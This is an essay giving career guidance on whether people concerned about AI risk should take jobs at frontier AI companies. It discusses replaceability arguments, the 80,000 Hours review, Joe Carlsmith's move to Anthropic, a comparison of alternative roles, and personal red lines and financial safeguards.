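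Other safeguards are financial. Companies could pay safety staff more in cash and less in shares, or let people who resign early keep a proportionate part of their equity. Having employees disclose what they own isn't enough. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) paid advisers more if the people they advised overestimated how much money was in a jar of coins. The advisers exaggerated even more when they had to disclose this incentive, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

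Embedded evaluators could also help if staff were free to speak to them, because an evaluator can combine several people's accounts without naming anyone. Employees can also take precautions, such as living on much less than they earn and deciding in advance what would make them resign.

### What kinds of influence the cases support

Employees have done best when they asked for something specific that the company could grant without slowing down, such as an end to non-disparagement agreements. They have done much worse when they asked for resources that a product team also wanted. Google's employees persuaded the company to give up a contract, but Google had many other sources of income. No group of employees has yet persuaded a frontier company to stop improving its models, which would mean giving up its main business. The pauses of 2026 were short and followed accidents that had alarmed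 managers as well as staff.

The case for joining a company to slow it down is therefore weak unless a large part of the workforce is willing to act together. There is a better case for joining to build a particular safeguard. Employees can also give the public credible information about what people inside believe, and Coxon and Hubinger did this more effectively than any of their predecessors. They did not need to change the company first, and Coxon did it after only four months there.

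Cases that become public aren't a fair sample of what employees achieve. Suppose staff raise 100 serious objections, and managers quietly accept 40 and reject 50. The other ten become public, and employees win two of those. An outsider would see a success rate of 20%, but the true rate would be 42%. If managers had quietly accepted only five and rejected 85, the outsider would still see 20%, but the true rate would be 7%. Companies could publish anonymised totals of the safety objections their staff raise and what managers do about them, and an embedded evaluator could check those totals.

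## Choosing where to work

Someone with a job offer has to decide before specialists agree about races and side effects. They need to estimate what they would do in the job, what would happen if they turned it down, and what they would do instead.

### Would someone else do the work anyway?

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a person declined it. Suppose, as an illustration, that an engineer would do 100 units of harm in a job at an AI company and that the next candidate would do 90. By taking the job, the engineer adds only 10 units. But if there is an even chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, the expected addition is

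½ × 10 + ½ × 100 = 55

The same calculation applies to a job that does good. If an engineer would do 100 units of good and the next candidate would do 90, the engineer adds 10 by taking the job. If there is also a 50% chance that nobody else would fill the post, the engineer adds an expected 55. Anyone who uses replaceability to excuse taking a harmful job should also use it to discount the good they would do in a beneficial one.

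The calculation leaves out what happens to the other candidate. Suppose the engineer takes the harmful job and the other candidate fills a vacancy at a rival company, doing 90 units of harm there. The total is then 190 units instead of 90, so the engineer's decision has added 100 units.

80,000 Hours thinks the replaceability argument is weak, partly because companies seem to be short of talent. They pay high salaries and hire fast, which suggests that an extra person means extra work gets done. An offer is also evidence that the applicant would do the job better than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the job is harmful. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight, and that there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even if someone else would.

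Halberstadt disagrees about alignment jobs at frontier companies. Plenty of talented engineers want these jobs, so a refusal won't slow OpenAI "one jot", and the person who takes the job instead probably won't care about extinction. Suppose an alignment researcher who does care would do 100 units of good through research and 120 units of harm by helping the company release models. One who doesn't care would do the same harm but only 60 units of good. The totals are −20 and −60, so if someone who doesn't care would otherwise fill the job, the researcher who cares improves matters by 40 units by taking it, even though the work is harmful overall. If the job would otherwise stay empty, taking it makes matters worse by 20 units. With these numbers, the researcher who cares should accept unless the chance that the job would otherwise stay empty is above two in three.

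Halberstadt admits that similar reasoning might justify capabilities research, and has no clear-cut answer beyond a sense that capabilities research is obviously bad while alignment research is borderline. The example suggests a better answer, which is that worry about extinction may change which problems an alignment researcher chooses but would barely change a capabilities engineer's work. Most of the 40-unit gain therefore disappears for capabilities research.

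A commenter called RationalElf used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If equally good people are queuing for alignment jobs, those who worry about extinction are free to do something else. RationalElf doubts that the other candidates are that good, but thinks the evaluators at METR and the youth organisation Encode are also short of people, probably reduce risk more per person, and can probably only hire people who care about extinction. Suppose a company job is twice as important as one at METR. If an engineer would do 200 units of good in the company job and the next candidate would do 180, the engineer would add only 20 by taking it. If the engineer would do 100 units of good at METR, and the job would otherwise be equally likely to stay empty or go to someone who would do 90, the engineer would add 55 on average.

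Halberstadt replied that the advice was for people who would otherwise work outside AI safety, and that anyone who already has a more useful safety job should keep it. Halberstadt, for example, would otherwise have an ordinary software job. The two therefore disagree less than they first seemed to, because the answer depends mostly on what job a person would otherwise have.

Researchers are also harder to replace if many of them act together. A company can replace one researcher fairly easily but not half of them. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying employees of frontier companies about a conditional pledge to join a coordinated work stoppage. Nobody who signed would have to stop work until enough colleagues had also signed. Signing could still be risky if managers see the names before the pledge takes effect.

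### The 80,000 Hours review

The most detailed career guidance on this choice is the review by 80,000 Hours, first published in June 2023 and last substantially revised in August 2024. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It separates jobs by their main effect, and singles out four kinds that might greatly reduce risk:

- technical safety research and engineering
- some research and advocacy on AI governance
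- designing and carrying out a company's safety policies
- information security, such as protecting a model's weights from thieves

80,000 Hours recommends avoiding both research that makes models more powerful and jobs in areas such as product, marketing, fundraising, sales and operations. It makes an exception for applicants who trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. It also guesses that some support jobs are useful, such as helping a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company.

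How responsible a company is matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful models is beneficial at any company, but that the benefit of communications work depends on the company. It advises applicants to judge companies by costly actions, such as large expenditures, rather than by their statements or the beliefs of staff who chose to work there.

One rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its primary effects is faster progress towards transformative AI, at least until somebody knows how to build it safely. 80,000 Hours calls the rule "pretty reasonable" but not always decisive. A safety job can speed AI up and still reduce risk overall, and some capabilities work speeds up the field much less than training larger models does. Slowing down now could also create an overhang of computing power, and an unusually responsible company, if one exists,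 might keep careless ones out by moving quickly.

The advice became more cautious between the 2023 and 2024 versions. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and might be beneficial. It also thought that the biggest effect of working at a leading company early in a career was probably career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials and savings that help people do more later. In the 2024 version, 80,000 Hours still rates this career capital among the best available, but is wary of taking a harmful job to get it, because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical actions. It recommends looking hard for another way to learn the same skills.

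### How the advisers divided

The review draws on three surveys of experts. 80,000 Hours published one of them, *Anonymous advice*, in which it asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. The eleven who replied did so before the first version of the review came out. Their answers divide roughly into three against such jobs, four open to them, and four that set conditions or were sceptical by default. Because 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask and only half replied, the reasons people gave are more informative than the totals.

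One of the opponents argued that some alignment problems need years of work that nobody can hurry. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, and people have only five years between the arrival of AGI and disaster. They can do half the work in those five years, so they need to spend 10 years on the other half before AGI arrives, and building AGI sooner leaves less time for it.

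One person who was open to capabilities jobs pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would be an increase of 1/6,000. If everyone contributed equally, one more researcher would bring progress forward by about an hour and a half each year. But an opponent of these jobs said that a few top researchers and engineers produce much of the field's progress. Someone 100 times as productive as the average would bring it forward by about six days a year. Frontier companies try to hire the most productive people, so the average probably understates the effect of a person who gets an offer.

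The advisers who set conditions differed about what would make a job acceptable:

- One favoured taking a capabilities job to learn skills, provided the person kept friends who worry about AI risk, but favoured taking one to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior.
- Another advised against removing obstacles to AGI, for example by making large models cheaper to train, unless the work clearly helped alignment or the researcher limited its harm. This adviser told students not to worry, because most student projects make little difference.
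- A third thought a capabilities researcher could do more good than harm by building trust between the leading companies. Lowering one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it by 1% would be enough to justify the job, while 0.1% might not be.

Few people could measure a 1% change in one company's trust in another, but the condition is still useful because it requires a person to name the good they expect to do. The same adviser suggested that people who can't judge their effect on these relationships should stay out of capabilities research.

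### What has changed since August 2024

When 80,000 Hours last revised its review, METR had no staff working inside Anthropic, Anthropic still promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, and AI did much less of the companies' research. 80,000 Hours' newer advice is more urgent. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) describes "an all-hands-on-deck situation" and calls it quite plausible that transformative AI will arrive within five years. The job board has stopped listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It still lists junior posts in these fields because people could later use the skills they learn there to work on AI.

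Short timelines make career capital less valuable, because people have less time to use it. Suppose someone could do 10 units of good a year at a nonprofit now, or spend two years learning at a company, doing no good or harm there, and then do 15 units a year. The company route does more good over ten years (120 units against 100) but less over five (45 against 50), and the two are equal at six. An 80,000 Hours summary of a May 2026 interview likewise advises people to weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks, since a new graduate has far less influence than a senior official.

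80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that people who already work at a frontier company have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". One of its examples is OpenAI's current staff, who obtained clarifications and commitments from the company after raising concerns about its political activities. The others are people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung, its former governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a research group. Their careers suggest that experience at a company can be valuable elsewhere, and that people needn't stay long after gaining it.

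In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd called frontier companies some of the best places for alignment research. He said this is partly because staff can see an idea through into a product. But he warned that people should question their motives if they conclude that the most useful job is also a famous and highly paid one, because that conclusion is convenient. He wants anyone who joins to have a concrete strategy that they couldn't carry out elsewhere. He also thinks that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to leave after a couple of years, and that few people can improve a company they consider reckless by working there.

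Todd attributes much of the disagreement about jobs at AI companies to different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People who think disaster is very likely and alignment research hopeless see little point in joining, while those who expect humanity to get through want to improve the odds. This explains only part of the disagreement, because some very worried people join anyway. Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, though according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he gives roughly even odds of things going well if people remain reckless. People's choices may depend more on whether they think safety work can help than on how likely they think catastrophe is.

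*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against taking any job at a frontier AI company. It says that anyone such a company would hire as a machine-learning researcher can probably already do good research elsewhere, and that the companies offer little mentoring. This argument is strong for experienced researchers who want to build skills, but weaker for people in security or policy, who may learn things at a company that no outside organisation could teach.

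The post also gives reasons to doubt the plan of joining a company to warn the public at a critical moment. Senior staff will probably see the most important secrets first, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. There may never be a single piece of evidence that would convince outsiders, so the person may keep waiting for stronger evidence. Coxon's warning didn't depend on such a secret, but anyone who plans to reveal a particular hidden danger should expect all of these problems.

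### Joe Carlsmith's decision

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his choice in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team studying the risks of advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help design the document describing how its model Claude should behave. He thought his background suited him especially well to this work, which would make him harder to replace, and he expected to learn how companies make decisions about safety in practice.

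Carlsmith raised the objection that most of the danger of an AI takeover may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, and that writing better instructions wouldn't prevent this. He still thought the work was worth trying, because an AI might also cause a catastrophe while following badly chosen instructions, and because the instructions affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

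Carlsmith believed Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it, but warned that the comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He also said the company's overall effect was "not a decisive crux". By default, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation does, so a person at a harmful company should expect to do harm, but a particular job can have a different effect. He knew safety researchers at companies he thought more harmful than Anthropic, and believed their working there was morally right and had good effects.

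Carlsmith agreed that Anthropic might already employ too much of the field's safety talent, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave other organisations short of staff. He took a job there anyway, which he described as mostly "biting the bullet". He also expected the job to affect what he said and believed, gave some weight to the influence of salary and shares, and recognised that people might take his decision as an endorsement.

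His safeguards addressed most of these costs:

- **Speech.** Before joining, he agreed that Anthropic would approve only public writing about his work there. He could write freely about other subjects if he made clear that he spoke for himself, though he would keep the communications team informally updated.
- **Money.** He planned to live so that he could comfortably leave, and could afford for Anthropic's shares and his other AI investments to lose value.
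- **Beliefs.** He had already published many of his main views, which gives him and others something to compare his later opinions with. He also planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company.
- **Endorsement.** He wrote that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might be the cause, and that neither it nor anyone else had an adequate plan for superintelligence.

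Carlsmith said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted. This test is useful because he can check it himself and readers can check part of it. In 2026 he published an essay making a strong case for preparing to restrain AI development, so his job had not stopped him from writing about a subject awkward for his employer.

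Carlsmith's other tests depend more on his future judgement. He thought Anthropic might someday have to drop out of the race, but didn't say what would make him leave if it refused. If working there changed his views, he might not notice that he should leave. He did not want to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might persuade him with good arguments.

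One commenter said the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested Carlsmith campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. The first commenter was right to ask about alternatives. Carlsmith said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain that comparison. His post is therefore more useful for understanding the drawbacks of joining a company than for judging whether joining was his best option.

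### Comparing the options

Todd recommends making a short list of jobs that could plausibly do a lot of good and then choosing mainly by personal fit. The table summarizes seven common options, though individual jobs vary a great deal.

| Option | Likely impact | Access | Independence | Career capital | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | Can put safeguards into frontier models | Unreleased models, staff and computing power | Low | Very strong, but some employers may worry about conflicts of interest | Often hard, because of pay and shares |
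| Company capabilities team | Mainly speeds AI up | Excellent, especially to training methods | Low | Very strong in engineering | Often hard, for the same reasons |
| Government institute | Can inform officials who make rules | Some unreleased models and classified knowledge | Independent of companies but not of politicians | Strong in testing and policy | Fairly easy |
| Outside evaluator | Can find dangers and press companies to fix them | Whatever companies allow | Fairly high, within the terms of access | Strong in testing and safety engineering | Fairly easy |
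| Policy group | Can prepare rules for officials to adopt | Mostly public information and personal contacts | Depends on its funders | Strong in government, weaker in engineering | Fairly easy |
| Academia | Can produce open research and train others | Mostly public models, with less computing power | High | Strong, but a doctorate takes years | Hard partway through a degree |
| Advocacy | Can create demand for new rules, or a backlash | Mostly public information | High towards companies, lower towards donors | Strong in communications and campaigning | Easy, though a public position may limit later jobs |

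Access and independence tend to conflict, but a person can have them at different times. One adviser in the 80,000 Hours survey was most excited by alignment researchers who spend part of their careers inside companies and part outside.

The order in which someone takes jobs can matter. According to 80,000 Hours, governments and independent evaluators may be concerned about an applicant's history at a company, especially if the applicant still owns shares in it. Leung's move shows that a company background doesn't rule out a senior government job. Planning to sell shares when the company allows it can make a similar move easier.

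Vacancies outside the companies may be harder to fill. 80,000 Hours points out that government institutes can't match company salaries. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that METR has said it has about 20 useful projects but staff for only two or three. METR and many other safety groups need engineers because much safety work now consists of building systems to test and monitor AI. An engineer who could join either METR or a company's large safety team may therefore contribute more at METR, even if the company has better equipment.

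People who don't do research have good options too. Todd says that very few people understand both AI and government, and that safety organisations need managers, accountants, lawyers and recruiters. Someone considering similar work at a frontier company can usefully compare it with these jobs, because an accountant there mostly helps the company build models, while one at METR helps test more of them.

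Personal fit can outweigh a difference in importance between two jobs. Someone who would be an excellent civil servant but an average researcher may do more good at a government institute than on a famous safety team. At a frontier company, fit also includes temperament. 80,000 Hours thinks such jobs suit people who understand the risks very well, question what they are told, keep secrets, and are less sensitive than average to money and social pressure. Applicants are poor judges of their own sensitivity to money and social pressure, so they could ask friends who have seen them give up something valuable or disagree with a group.

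### Before accepting an offer

Applicants have the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and accepting it. Carlsmith used this time to agree with the company on what he could publish. Others could ask who chooses their projects, whether managers can move them to capabilities work, what they may tell outside evaluators, and when they would own their shares. They should ask for the answers in writing, since the manager who gives them may leave.

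The job can also change during recruitment. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that suggested other jobs to people who had applied to work on catastrophic risks. If an applicant wanted to test models for deception but is offered a job making coding agents faster, they have a new decision to make, even at the same company and salary.

Todd advises applicants to look at a company's specific decisions, such as whether it kept its promises when they became hard to keep, and to ask people who know its leaders well about the leaders' character. Former employees are a useful source because they have less reason to defend the company, though some may have reasons to attack it. 80,000 Hours recommends discussing the choice with people outside the company who also worry about AI risk.

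### Red lines and the freedom to leave

A red line is an event that a person decides in advance to resign over. Halberstadt recommends publishing red lines before joining, so that friends can hold the employee to them. Todd suggests writing them down as commitments to close friends who are willing to be blunt, because standards can slip gradually.

"I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is a poor red line, because an employee can always decide that the latest decision wasn't quite reckless. A better one names something observable:

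- The company releases a model that has crossed one of its danger thresholds without the safeguards it had promised.
- A manager moves the employee from safety work to capabilities work for more than three months.
- The company stops the employee from reporting a serious danger to its board or to a regulator.

A red line about a company's promises should quote its policy as it stood when the employee joined. Otherwise the company can move the line by changing the policy, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to stop unilaterally. Employees may have good reasons to revise a red line, but they should do so before the event it describes happens, and explain the change beforehand to the people who have a copy.

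Confidentiality makes red lines harder to enforce, since friends often can't know whether the company has crossed one. A friend could ask regularly, perhaps every six months, whether any line has been crossed and whether the employee would still accept the job today. The employee can answer yes or no without revealing a secret. This relies on the employee's honesty, but it is harder to lie to a friend than to put off thinking about the question.

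Employees can respond to some problems without resigning. One adviser in the 80,000 Hours survey recommended spending at least 95% of work time doing the job well and the rest asking questions and objecting when necessary, because managers listen more to people who perform well. The review also suggests choosing a few important issues, watching for changes in one's own job, and keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success. Some employees may be able to spend part of their work time with an outside safety group.

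Depending on a salary can make a red line much harder to act on. In 2023, 80,000 Hours recommended that people in any career save enough to cover at least 6 to 12 months of expenses. Company salaries make this easy for people who don't raise their spending to match. Someone who takes home $300,000 a year and spends $60,000 saves enough each year to cover another four years of expenses, but if they spend $250,000, they save enough for only about ten weeks.

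Shares need a separate plan, because even an employee with plenty of savings may hesitate to give up a much larger sum. The simplest precaution is to treat shares as worthless until they can be sold, and to decide before joining how much money one would give up to leave. Coxon, who left with no Anthropic shares, could tell Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". People who stay until their shares vest can still leave and speak out, but should expect others to ask why they waited.
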